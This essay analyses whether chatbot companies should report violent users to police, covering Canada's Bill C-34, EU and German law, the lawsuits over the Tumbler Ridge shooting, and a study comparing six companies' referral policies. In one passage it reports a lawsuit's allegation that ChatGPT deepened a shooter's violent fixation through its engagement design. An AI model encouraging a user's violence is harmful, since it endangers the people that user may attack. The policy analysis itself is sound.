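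Other critics think it goes too far. An opinion article in the Epoch Times about its AI provisions argues that unclear obligations and large penalties will push companies to do more than the law requires. That seems more likely under section 51, where a company that missed a threat could face millions in penalties, than under the guidelines, where it would face none.

The European Union already has a legal duty to report. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, covers any hosting service that becomes aware of information raising a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. The company must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country is involved, it can inform Europol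 or the authorities where it is established. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Article 8 forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor, so Article 18 concerns what a company has already learned.

Whether Article 18 covers chatbots depends on whether they count as hosting, which means storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. Social networks and cloud drives fit easily. A chatbot that saves a user's messages so that he can return to them seems to fit too, but the model's replies fit less well because the user did not provide them. A company could also argue that it mainly generates text and that storage is incidental. The better reading is probably that the saved messages count, although the Act does not mention chatbots. If Article 18 applies, OpenAI's threshold may be too high for Europe, because a suspected crime can be likely without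 being imminent.

In Germany, section 138 of the Criminal Code says that people must tell the authorities or the person threatened if they credibly learn of a planned murder, or of certain other serious crimes, while it can still be prevented. Failing to do so carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. An employee reading chats in Germany could therefore have a personal duty to report an actual plan, though not a disturbing fantasy, even if the employer had no such duty.

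In the United States, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act allows a company to refer a user to the police but does not require it to. Owen and Hayes point to two state laws that regulate chatbots more directly. California's Companion Chatbots Act, in force since January 2026, requires safety protocols and crisis referrals and lets families sue. Texas prohibits companies from deploying AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence. Both laws concern how a chatbot interacts with its user, and neither requires a company to tell the police that the user may attack someone else.

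| Rule | Trigger | Who must hear | Penalty | Does it compel searching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's statute on therapists | A patient communicates a serious threat against an identifiable victim | Victim and police | Damages | No |
| Lior's proposal | Software flags a user and people review the flag | Depends on the case: police or an emergency contact | Damages | No |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Awareness of information suggesting a crime against life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | No |
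| German Criminal Code, section 138 | Credible knowledge of a planned murder or other listed crime | Authorities or the person threatened | Up to five years in prison | No |
| Bill C-34, section 17 (guidelines) | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | RCMP | None | No |
| Bill C-34, section 51 | A user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure | Nobody; the chatbot directs the user to a crisis service | Up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue | In effect, by software |

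### Establishing a duty through the courts

Even if Parliament passes C-34 next year, the law could leave open what legal duties OpenAI had in 2025, which courts may decide. The parents of a girl whom the shooter critically wounded brought the first claim in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March 2026, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the planning (Fortune, 2026). In April, families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. Their lawyers told the Canadian Press that they chose California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. They also said that the largest punitive award in Canadian history was C$1.5 million (Darpan Magazine, 2026).

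One of the two main claims in the April suits, according to Michigan Public (2026), is that OpenAI was negligent because it did not report the shooter. Lawyers often call this failure to warn. In product cases the phrase usually means not telling customers about a product's dangers, but here it means not telling the police about the shooter. The families must show that OpenAI owed them a duty, that it broke that duty, and that a report would probably have prevented their injuries. OpenAI's point that the shooter's messages never mentioned the school is aimed at the requirement in *Tarasoff* that the victims be identifiable.

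The other claim is that ChatGPT was a dangerously defective product. Mother Jones reported that one of the suits alleges ChatGPT "deepened the Shooter's violent fixation" and pushed her towards the attack because of how OpenAI had designed it to engage with users. This claim doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI read the conversations. The families would need to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective and that the defect contributed to the shooting. OpenAI can partly answer the claim with its count of more than 1,800 refusals.

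A verdict on the product claim alone would give companies a reason to change how their chatbots respond to violent talk, but not to call the police. Only the negligence claim could produce something like a duty to report. That duty might be vague, because a jury decides whether a company acted reasonably in a particular case and doesn't set a rule for later ones.

British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI in California on 21 September. Premier David Eby had already blamed the company for the September claims by 30 people who were present at the shooting, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province wants damages for the shooting and a court order requiring changes at OpenAI. The order could govern how the company handles the next alarming account. If OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms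 it promised after the attack, as the province alleges (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026), that would be a reason to prefer an order that a judge can enforce.

Judges have made orders of this sort on a small scale. In April 2026 a California court temporarily required OpenAI to keep one man's account locked after his former girlfriend sued, alleging that he had used ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). That order concerned a named user and a woman who said she was in immediate danger. An order telling OpenAI when to refer any of its users to the police would require the judge to write and supervise a referral policy, which courts are usually wary of doing. Before British Columbia filed its suit, a lawyer described the province's legal theory as new and the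 obstacles as real in kylaleelawyer's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*.

Florida has gone further than any of the civil plaintiffs by opening a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Two people died, and the accused gunman had allegedly talked at length with ChatGPT beforehand. Criminal law rarely punishes silence. But Florida treats someone who aids or counsels a crime as if he had committed it, so a case that ChatGPT's answers helped the gunman would fit the law better than a case that OpenAI failed to report him. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company had criminal intent or some other guilty state of mind, even though its software produced the answers with no employee involved. A conviction would alarm chatbot companies, but mostly about what their models tell people rather than about when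 to call the police.

### The incentive not to look

If a company is liable for dangers it has seen, it can protect itself by monitoring conversations less. It could switch off its classifiers, stop employing reviewers or design the service so that staff can't read conversations. The police would then get fewer warnings than they do when companies decide for themselves what to report. Lior raises this objection to broad versions of her own proposal, but it also applies to the narrow version, because a company with no reviewers can never meet the condition that triggers the duty.

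She replies that courts would probably reject "willful blindness" now that the harm is so well documented. That may be too optimistic. In American law, willful blindness usually means that someone believed a particular fact was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI certainly knows that a few of its users are planning violence, but that is different from suspecting a particular user and choosing not to check his chats.

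Courts could instead hold companies to what they *should* have known, as the *Tarasoff* court did with therapists. That would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but a company can know what its users are planning only if it searches their conversations. The narrow duty would become a duty to monitor everyone, which Owen and Hayes feared. Courts may also treat a search that a government makes a company do on its behalf as the government's own, and Lior warns of possible Fourth Amendment violations. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's effects on Charter rights, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may engage.

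Experience with child abuse material suggests that a duty to report would discourage companies from searching less than some fear. American providers must report the material they find but don't have to search for it, and OpenAI searches anyway. Companies have other reasons to search, such as protecting their reputations, keeping advertisers and removing abusive users. But matching a known image costs little and rarely produces mistakes, whereas a company that searches for violent intent must pay people to read ambiguous messages and then risk a lawsuit over each one they misjudge. Companies would therefore have a stronger incentive to stop searching for violence, though probably not strong enough to make a large company give up screening altogether.

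Legislators could also reward companies for reviewing flagged conversations by protecting them from damages if they review the flags properly and act on them in good faith. California gives therapists similar protection once they have made reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. If a chatbot law protected companies only when they made a referral, reviewers would refer every doubtful case. The law would therefore also have to protect careful decisions not to refer, which requires someone outside the company who can judge whether those decisions were careful.

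Section 58 of C-34 would make it harder for a company to stop reviewing conversations without anyone noticing. A company that did so would have to tell the Commission that it had no criteria for notifying the police, or report a sudden fall in notifications. The Commission could not fine the company for that alone, but it could ask why the company had found nobody worth reporting among tens of millions of users when its competitors had found hundreds. The family of a future victim could raise the same question before a jury.

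## The case for leaving the decision to companies

US law allows but does not require a company to tell the police about a dangerous user, so each company decides whom to refer. The best argument for leaving the law this way is that danger is hard to define in advance. Legislators who want to compel reports have to specify which messages companies must report, and people who type the same words may have very different intentions.

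### Judgment against a fixed rule

"I'm going to kill him on Friday" could be a line from a screenplay, a boast about a video game or a real plan to kill a business partner. A reviewer can often tell which from the rest of the conversation. OpenAI said in its April 2026 notice that it has people assess what its software flags partly because automated systems may pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. A rule that depended on explicit threats would flag the screenwriter and miss any dangerous user who never made a threat.

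This argument works well against a rule with a fixed trigger. Section 51 of Canada's Bill C-34, for example, would require a chatbot to end the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill, and making the company call the police every time that happened would be a bad idea. The argument is weaker against Lior's proposed negligence duty, under which staff would still weigh the whole conversation and a court would later judge whether they had done so reasonably.

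Companies can also revise their criteria faster than a parliament can amend a law. OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the Tumbler Ridge shooting and announced the change within weeks of the attack. Bill C-34, by contrast, was still in committee in December.

But OpenAI moved quickly partly because of government pressure. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Canadian ministers met OpenAI executives on 24 February and were disappointed that the company had offered no "concrete changes". The justice minister threatened legislation, and two days later O'Leary sent the letter with OpenAI's new commitments. OpenAI lowered its threshold in a few weeks and could raise it again once ministers lose interest. Without a duty to publish its criteria, it would not have to tell anyone.

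The most practical worry about a legal duty is that companies would report far too many people. Suppose a report costs a company C$100 in staff time, and failing to report someone who goes on to attack costs it C$10 million. The company would then save money by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. The risk of losing customers might make it a little more careful, but it would not pay for the police visits or compensate people questioned about harmless fiction they had written.

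Child abuse reporting gives some idea of the effects of compulsory reporting. Grossman and colleagues (2024, cited in Cheon and colleagues) studied the American system and found that many reports were of poor quality and that law enforcement was overloaded. Reports of planned violence could be worse, because intentions are harder to recognise than illegal images.

This is mainly an objection to penalizing companies only when they fail to report. A legal duty to report would replace a company's incentive to stay silent with an incentive to report nearly everyone who sounds alarming, unless the law also protected careful decisions not to report.

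### How OpenAI's threshold changed

OpenAI published a threshold for referring users to the police on 26 August 2025, about two months after it closed Van Rootselaar's account. It appeared in *Helping people when they need it most*, which was largely about users in distress. As Al-Sibai noted in Futurism, the passage about the police was in the middle of a long post, and it made many people angry. A small team would review the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. If reviewers found an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may" refer the case to the police. It would not refer people who were a danger only to themselves, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

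OpenAI typically made only 15 to 30 referrals to police a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of a Wall Street Journal report. It describes a meeting at which some employees pushed for more referrals, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. If the summary is accurate, the company's use of its discretion included a real debate about where to set the threshold, but nobody outside the company could follow it.

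The August notice did not mention the target, means or timing of an attack, so until February 2026 outsiders did not know that these details had mattered. That month, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI no longer insisted on them.

OpenAI announced the change in its notice of 28 April and reworded the threshold. It now notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This sounds firmer than the earlier "may refer" and covers more, because a user can pose a risk without making a threat. The new wording also omits "serious physical", although the same passage makes clear that OpenAI means planned violence.

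The word "imminent" is still there after all these revisions, but it is now harder to apply. If a user has given no date, a reviewer has to infer that an attack is close from other signs, such as a sudden change in tone or a recent attempt to get a weapon. OpenAI wrote that there may be "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" even when such details are missing. Nearly anyone who is angry enough poses a potential risk of violence, so the decision depends largely on what reviewers count as credible.

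The looser criteria should reduce misses and increase false alarms. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 alarming accounts, of which ten belong to people planning an attack. Under a strict rule, they refer only users who have revealed a target, means and date: three planners and seven fantasists. They miss seven planners, but 30% of the people they refer are dangerous. Under a looser rule, they refer six planners and 94 others. They now miss only four planners, but just 6% of the people they refer are dangerous. For each additional planner they find, they raise 29 more false alarms.

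The trade-off need not be so unfavourable if reviewers also get better. OpenAI brought in mental-health and behavioural experts around the time it relaxed the criteria, and an expert who can recognise a harmless fantasy reduces false alarms without missing more people who are planning violence. The company has not published figures showing the combined effect. Its referrals have risen from a few dozen a year at most to more than 200 in three months, which is consistent with a much lower threshold, but better detection and more users would also raise the number.

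### What six companies tell their users

OpenAI has described its threshold in more detail than its competitors have. Cheon and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI using 27 public documents collected in October 2026, including privacy policies, terms of service, safety notices and policies on government requests. All six companies operate under the same American law, so the differences between them should mostly reflect their own choices.

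The researchers asked eight questions about each company, based on the conditions they think a justified referral should meet. The questions covered how serious and how imminent the harm must be, whether there must be an identifiable target, and who decides and on what basis. They also covered who receives the information, how much the company hands over, what it tells users in advance, and whether it informs them afterwards. Three of the researchers answered every question independently, making 48 judgments each. All three initially agreed on 40 of the 48 (83%). After they changed one rule for reading the documents and reconsidered seven answers, they agreed on 41 (85%). Where they disagreed, they used the majority answer.

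That is reasonable agreement for such vague documents, but some of the questions were easy. For example, no company promised to notify users after a referral, so the evaluators had little to disagree about. They agreed less about the limits on what a company hands over, with all three agreeing on only three of the six companies. The researchers acknowledge that their agreement shows that they applied their guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were right.

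The table gives their main results, using the rule that a document specifically about referrals takes precedence over a general privacy policy.

| Company | What can lead to a referral or disclosure | Must the harm be imminent? | Does a person decide? | What the company tells users in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Risk of violence to others | Yes | Yes, after trained staff review the context | The threshold and the steps leading to a referral |
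| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property; the company also reserves "sole discretion" | No mention | Not stated | The situations only |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No mention | Not stated; people may read some chats | The purpose only |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | Only in emergencies | Not stated | The situations only |
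| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, threats to rights or property, and other situations | No; an imminent injury is one example | Not stated; review may be automated or human | That detection can lead to the police, but not who decides |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property or personal safety | No mention | Not stated; staff may read some chats | The purpose only |

OpenAI was the only company that limited referrals to danger to life or physical safety. Microsoft comes closest to this, since it lists life-threatening emergencies separately, but it also allows itself to report crimes that put nobody in physical danger. The rest mention safety alongside property or legal rights. Under wording like Google's, a threat to kill someone and a threat to the company's property can both justify disclosure.

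OpenAI was also the only company that required the harm to be imminent. Anthropic mentions "imminent physical harm or death", but in its policy on requests from governments, so Cheon and colleagues did not count it. If that sentence also covers cases that Anthropic finds itself, its standard looks somewhat closer to OpenAI's. None of the six companies promised to refer a user only when it could identify who was in danger, although California's statute on therapists has a similar condition.

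Only OpenAI stated that people decide whether to make a referral. But Anthropic's staff also reviewed the messages of the woman in Florida before the company reported her in September, according to press reports that Cheon and colleagues cite. A company can do more than it has promised, so "not stated" in the table does not mean that software calls the police by itself. A promise still matters, because Anthropic could stop reviewing such cases without breaking any commitment that the researchers found.

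OpenAI was also the only company to rule out sending self-harm cases to the police. The other five may well have the same practice, but someone who wants to confide suicidal thoughts to their chatbots cannot learn that from the documents. Google and xAI write only that they may disclose information or share it outside the company, without naming the police as a recipient.

Leaving the decision to companies could have an advantage if they tried different thresholds for telling the police and everyone could see which worked best. Five of the six companies have not published anything precise enough to compare.

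### When a company's own documents disagree

Even OpenAI's place in the table depends on which of its documents one reads. Its April notice suggests that it reports people who pose an imminent and credible risk to others. Its US privacy policy, updated on 10 September, allows it to share users' data with government authorities for several other reasons, including to protect its own rights or property. It can also share data if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated its terms or the law, which seems to cover almost any rule-breaker.

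Cheon and colleagues took both positions. They first treated the broad privacy clauses as powers that the companies had kept, and all three evaluators concluded that OpenAI had not limited referrals to imminent danger. They then decided that a document dealing specifically with referrals should prevail, and all three concluded that OpenAI had limited them in this way. Because the evaluators agreed perfectly on opposite answers, the high agreement rate doesn't show which document OpenAI follows.

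Microsoft's result also depends on which of its documents prevails. Its questions and answers about government requests say that it discloses "limited information" to the police in an emergency. Its general privacy statement contains no such limit, and covers the contents of emails and stored files. If the general statement prevails, none of the six companies limits how much it hands over. The questions and answers were written for the company as a whole, so they may not apply to its chatbot, Copilot.

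On either reading, OpenAI is still the only company that describes human decisions and the steps leading to a referral, and no company specifies which facts would trigger one.

Companies have reasons to keep broad clauses, since they can't foresee every danger. A company that had promised to report only imminent violence would have to break that promise to report a credible plan for next year. But Cheon and colleagues suggest an easy fix: add a sentence to the privacy policy saying that referrals of conversations are subject to the safety notice. OpenAI could then revise the notice whenever it needed to, and users would at least know which document to read. The need for flexibility justifies letting a company change its rules, but not publishing two incompatible versions of them.

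### Criteria that outsiders cannot check

Clearer documents would not show whether a company applies its threshold well. OpenAI has not published its structured criteria, and outsiders see neither the conversations nor the reasons for a decision, so they can't tell whether a decision not to call the police was made carefully.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons, according to a summary of the story, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. The company told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons, and that it refers such cases to the authorities when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

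OpenAI may have been right not to report nearly all of the users who asked ChatGPT about poisons. People ask about poisons because they are writing a thriller, studying toxicology or wondering whether the chatbot will answer. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. If ordinary researchers ask questions that resemble a poisoner's, a law requiring a report for every such question would force companies to report many scientists to the police.

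But one user had reportedly suggested that the substance could be used to harm family members, according to 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*. 이 adds that it is unconfirmed whether the users were preparing a crime or testing the system. OpenAI's reviewers may have seen from the rest of that conversation that it was a test, or they may have thought the user was serious but found no sign that an attack was close. These explanations lead to very different views of the company's judgment, and OpenAI has published nothing that would help anyone choose between them.

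The case also exposes a weakness in the threshold. Imminence is a sensible test for someone who is angry and already has a gun, but a person who is still learning how to make a weapon may seriously intend an attack for months before it is imminent. OpenAI may have a legal reason for keeping the test, because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers emergencies that require disclosure "without delay". If the Act applies to chatbots, it is less clear that a company could legally report less immediate dangers. Legislators could fix that by permitting such reports without requiring them.

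One objection to publishing criteria is that they would teach dangerous people what to leave out. If OpenAI announced that it refers only users who give a date, someone planning an attack would avoid giving one. Cheon and colleagues answer this by asking companies to publish only the facts that justify a referral, not the methods they use to detect those facts. A user would hardly be surprised to learn that OpenAI gives weight to a target, a weapon and signs of preparation, and he still wouldn't know what its classifiers flag. Leaving out the date also helps him less now that reviewers can refer him without one.

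OpenAI has also promised, through O'Leary, to be transparent about its reports to the police and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. She offered to adapt the referral criteria to the Canadian context, although in October Cheon and colleagues found no document that described different criteria for different countries. According to Constantin, the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, and Rijo reported that the series would begin early that year.

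Users who think OpenAI has banned them unfairly can appeal, which gives the company some chance to discover its false alarms. Nobody appeals when it fails to call the police, because the person who might have objected doesn't know the conversation exists and the user has every reason to keep quiet. Publishing the number of referrals won't reveal these failures either. To find them, someone independent would have to read a sample of the accounts that OpenAI banned for violence but did not refer to the police, including some of the hundreds in the Journal's report.

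## The case for confidentiality with a narrow exception

Few of the users whom OpenAI banned for violence but did not report are likely to become attackers. Most are probably angry, unwell, bored or writing a thriller. People who want chatbot conversations to stay confidential start with these users. They accept that a company should sometimes call the police, but only when it has a strong reason and follows rules it has already published.

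### Why the conversation deserves protection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell another person. EFF, an American digital rights group, compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary. Its examples are asking how to get abortion pills and how to escape an abusive relationship. The woman police arrested in Florida in September said she had used Claude as a diary, according to a news report that Cheon and colleagues cite. Someone can write murderous thoughts in a diary for years without ever hurting anyone, and modern criminal law does not punish thoughts alone.

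A threat typed to a chatbot also frightens nobody, at least until an employee reads it. A man who shouts at his neighbour that he will kill her frightens her whether or not he means it, and the law can punish him for that. If he types the threat to a chatbot instead, the main reason left for calling the police is that he might carry it out, and most people who write such things don't.

Chat logs can also reveal more than a list of searches, because users explain themselves. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that with a chat log "there's no guessing at what your thought process is". Supporters of referral could argue from the same point that a company that can see what a user is thinking has less excuse for ignoring it, but a log is better evidence of what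 someone thought than of what they will do.

A mistaken referral is hard to undo. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a man to the San Francisco police over messages that allegedly threatened its chief executive and mentioned a gun, according to an Al Jazeera article that Grenada Chronicle republished. He told a newspaper that he was joking, and the police did not detain or charge him. Other users have gone to jail before any court decided whether they meant what they wrote.

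### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity in a 2004 article and a 2010 book. She argues that people always share information in some setting, and each setting has norms about where the information may go next. A patient who tells her doctor how much she drinks expects him to tell a specialist, but not her employer. If he tells her employer, he violates her privacy even if many other people already know that she drinks.

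Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as consent or confidentiality. Changing any of these creates a new flow that needs its own justification.

By this measure, each step in passing a conversation to the police creates a new flow of information. The user, who is usually both sender and subject, writes to get an answer. Flagging changes the purpose, and review and referral each add a recipient. If a prosecutor then uses the conversation, the purpose changes again, from preventing harm to punishment. Each step can look small, but together they turn a private confession into evidence against the user.

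The theory works best where people agree on the norms, as they mostly do about doctors. Nobody has settled the norms for chatbots, so Cheon and colleagues start from the premise that a company should use conversations only to respond to the user and must justify any other use. They acknowledge that this premise is a moral choice, not something they observed among users. Someone who thinks a company should act like a responsible bystander would instead ask it to justify staying silent.

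They defend their choice by pointing out that companies have much more information and power than their users. They also accept that a company may search conversations and have staff read some of them to prevent abuse, if it discloses the scope and standards. Their version of confidentiality therefore protects users much more from the state than from the company.

### Eight criteria

Cheon and colleagues compare chatbot conversations with three similar settings to decide when a company may go to the police. People also reveal dangerous thoughts in counselling, but to a professional who owes them confidentiality. Companies also store private messages on their servers, but the sender is writing to a person. Companies store and monitor online posts too, but people write posts for others to read, so the researchers don't apply the looser rules for posts to chats. They borrow mostly from the rules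 for counselling and private messages, which protect confidentiality except when there is serious danger.

They then compare three sets of American rules on disclosure to prevent harm: the federal health privacy law, HIPAA; the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act; and California's rules for psychotherapists. A condition that appears in all three is evidence of a shared judgment about when someone may break a confidence, while one that appears in only one can more easily be set aside.

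The researchers classify each criterion as *required*, *presumptive* or *recommended*. To justify a referral, a company must meet every required criterion. It must also meet each presumptive criterion unless a narrow exception applies, and it must publish that exception in advance. Recommended criteria give users more protection, but a referral can be justified without them.

| Criterion | Strength | Basis |
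|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | All three sets of rules |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | All three, in some form |
| Identifiable person, place or group at risk | Presumptive | California only |
| Judgment based on facts in the conversation, human review, and published deciding factors | Required | All three for the factual basis; the researchers propose the rest |
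| Police receive only cases of risk to others, not self-harm | Recommended | The researchers' proposal |
| Company discloses what types of information it hands over, and sends only what is necessary | Required | HIPAA and the Stored Communications Act |
| Separate control over using the conversation for punishment | Recommended, for the state | Federal rules on addiction treatment records |
| Notice to users | Required before any referral; recommended afterwards | HIPAA for advance notice; the researchers propose telling the user afterwards |

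The comparison does not by itself determine the strength of each condition. All three sets of rules mention imminence or urgency, yet the researchers make it presumptive, because a strict requirement would exclude someone who is clearly preparing an attack but has not set a date. None of the rules requires human review before a disclosure. The researchers do, because software makes mistakes and an arrest is hard to reverse. These choices are sensible, but someone who weighs the consequences differently could use the same laws to reach another list.

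Taken literally, the criteria would also rule out every referral now made by the six companies the researchers studied, because none has published which facts decide whether it makes one. Even a call to the police about a murder planned for tonight would fail the criteria, although the researchers recommend a referral in such a case. The duty to publish makes more sense as a standard for a company's policy than as a condition of each urgent call.

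### Four boundary cases

Cheon and colleagues test the criteria on four invented cases. In one, a user vents his anger and writes that he wants to kill people, but mentions no means, time or preparation. A reviewer reads the surrounding messages and concludes that he is expressing emotion or writing fiction, so the company does not call the police, though it may suggest counselling.

Such a case is hard to recognise. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. A reviewer may therefore have to read more of an innocent person's history to clear him than the software needed to flag him, so keeping his conversations from the police can mean that the company sees more of them.

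In another case, a user writes that he will hurt a specific person tonight with a weapon he already has. The threatened harm is serious and imminent, and the target is clear. If a reviewer finds the threat credible in context, the company refers it to the police, but sends only the threat and what they need to identify the people involved. Even here the criteria can't prevent every false alarm. The San Francisco messages, for example, allegedly named a target and a weapon, but their author says he was joking.

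The hardest case is a user who writes that he has bought a gun to carry out an attack but gives no date or place. His case meets neither presumptive test. The company may still refer him to the police under the narrow exception if his means and preparations are concrete and a reviewer confirms that he intends to attack and could realistically do it.

The last user writes that he will harm his family and then kill himself. Cheon and colleagues would have the company treat these as separate risks. It would assess the threat to his family against the ordinary criteria and direct him to crisis support for the risk to himself. Any report to the police would cover only the threat to his family. This may separate the risks too sharply, because a man who does not expect to survive has less to lose, which makes his threat more credible, and officers going to the house would need to know that he is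 suicidal.

### The criteria in June 2025

Cheon and colleagues cite Tumbler Ridge as a reason for having an exception, but they do not apply their criteria to OpenAI's decision in June 2025. By OpenAI's own account, the company had messages about gun violence, which meets the test of serious harm, but its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. The attack came eight months later, so even someone who knew it was coming would have struggled to call it imminent. OpenAI has not said that the messages identified anyone in danger. On these facts alone, the criteria would not support a referral.

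The alleged messages about having access to guns and targeting real places make it more plausible that the exception applies. But the exception requires concrete preparations, and having access to a gun is different from getting one for an attack. The public extracts do not show that reviewers could have read about any such preparations before the ban.

Her access to guns is uncertain. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, cites press reports that police removed guns from the home in 2024 and returned them less than a month before the shooting. If so, those guns were not in the house in June 2025, though she may have been able to reach others. Under the exception, a company's reviewer must confirm that an attack is realistic, but the facts that would confirm it may be in police files.

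OpenAI has since said that it would now refer the account to the police, but its revised threshold is looser than this exception, which requires evidence of means and preparations. Whether the account met the exception probably depends on the dated messages from before the ban.

### A judge between referral and punishment

Suppose the police receive a conversation, visit the user, and find no weapon and no plan. The referral has served its purpose, but prosecutors may still charge him over what he typed. Cheon and colleagues consider prosecution a separate use of the conversation, which needs its own justification even if the company was right to call the police.

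They propose that a court review the case before prosecutors can use a referred conversation to punish someone for the conversation itself. Their model is a federal law that bars prosecutors from using drug and alcohol treatment records against a patient without a court order or the patient's consent. The judge could ask whether the referral met the first four criteria, and whether the user had done anything beyond typing, such as preparing an attack. Prosecutors could still use the log as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules.

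This protection would make referrals easier to defend. If a person who poses no threat risks a police visit but not a conviction for his own messages, a false alarm does him less harm, and a company can reasonably report cases it is less sure about. The proposal also fits the purpose of a referral, which is to stop an attack.

But police could still arrest and hold someone before a judge reviewed the conversation, as happened to the Brazilian suspect. A company also cannot promise its users this protection, because legislators would have to create it.

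### Why some oppose compelled screening

Cheon and colleagues would let companies search for danger but restrict what they do with what they find. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, objects to the state making companies search at all. She told Al Jazeera that forcing them to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far for me". She added that chatbots may give people information that helps them commit mass killings, and she finds that concern hard to dismiss. Her objection is to compulsion, so a company that screens by choice could still report what it finds.

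Hannaford makes a constitutional argument based on the Canadian Charter, which protects people against unreasonable searches. He cites *R. v. Duarte*, a 1990 Supreme Court of Canada decision, for the principle that the state cannot use intermediaries to get information it could not lawfully obtain itself. He argues that a law pressing companies to hand over suspicious chats would in effect make them police deputies, without a judge approving each search. He wants the state to get private user data only with a warrant, and only for serious, imminent and credible threats.

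Warrants protect people well when the police already suspect someone. They protect people much less when only the company has seen the messages, because the police don't know to ask a judge for one. Requiring a warrant even for conversations a company volunteers could delay the response to a user who says he will attack tonight.

Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a reporting standard for chatbots would presumably extend to nearly everything people write, because technology companies also handle emails, text messages and documents in cloud storage. It is hard to explain why a company should have to search for a violent fantasy typed to ChatGPT but not for the same fantasy in an online document. Instead of compulsory monitoring, Geist would make companies publish their standards and annual totals. If the standards proved too strict, he would have the government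 develop uniform ones. He accepts regulation of how companies decide, but opposes requiring them to monitor users or lowering the threshold for reporting.

Opponents also expect compulsory searches to spread to new subjects. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026), a paper on a European proposal for scanning private communications, warns that systems built to find illegal content can easily expand to cover "risky" behaviour. Its example of a care robot that reports on a lonely man is imagined, so it illustrates the concern but is not evidence that this will happen.

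### Does monitoring silence people?

If either argument for confidentiality is right, people will confide less when they know a company may report them. Researchers call this a chilling effect. Some of the best-known measurements of it date from after June 2013, when leaks by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much online activity the agency was monitoring.

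In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million views in all. The articles covered subjects such as suicide attacks and matched terrorism keywords that the US government used to monitor social media. He used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of the data before and after an event, in this case the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Monthly views dropped immediately by about 854,000, or almost 30%.

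Much of that drop depended on the article about Hamas, whose traffic soared during two conflicts in Gaza. Without that article, the immediate fall was about 540,000 views, or just under 20%. Monthly views of the remaining articles had been growing by about 30,000 a month before the revelations and shrank by about 33,000 a month afterward. When the Hamas article was included, the long-term trend did not change significantly.

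Penney had no true control group, because the news could affect everyone at once, but he adjusted for Wikipedia's total traffic. Articles on US security forces, which he used for comparison, lost much less traffic, according to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, and that supports his explanation. However, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, making the later fall look larger. When Penney asked 415 people how likely they were to avoid these topics if the government was watching, the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the unlikely side.

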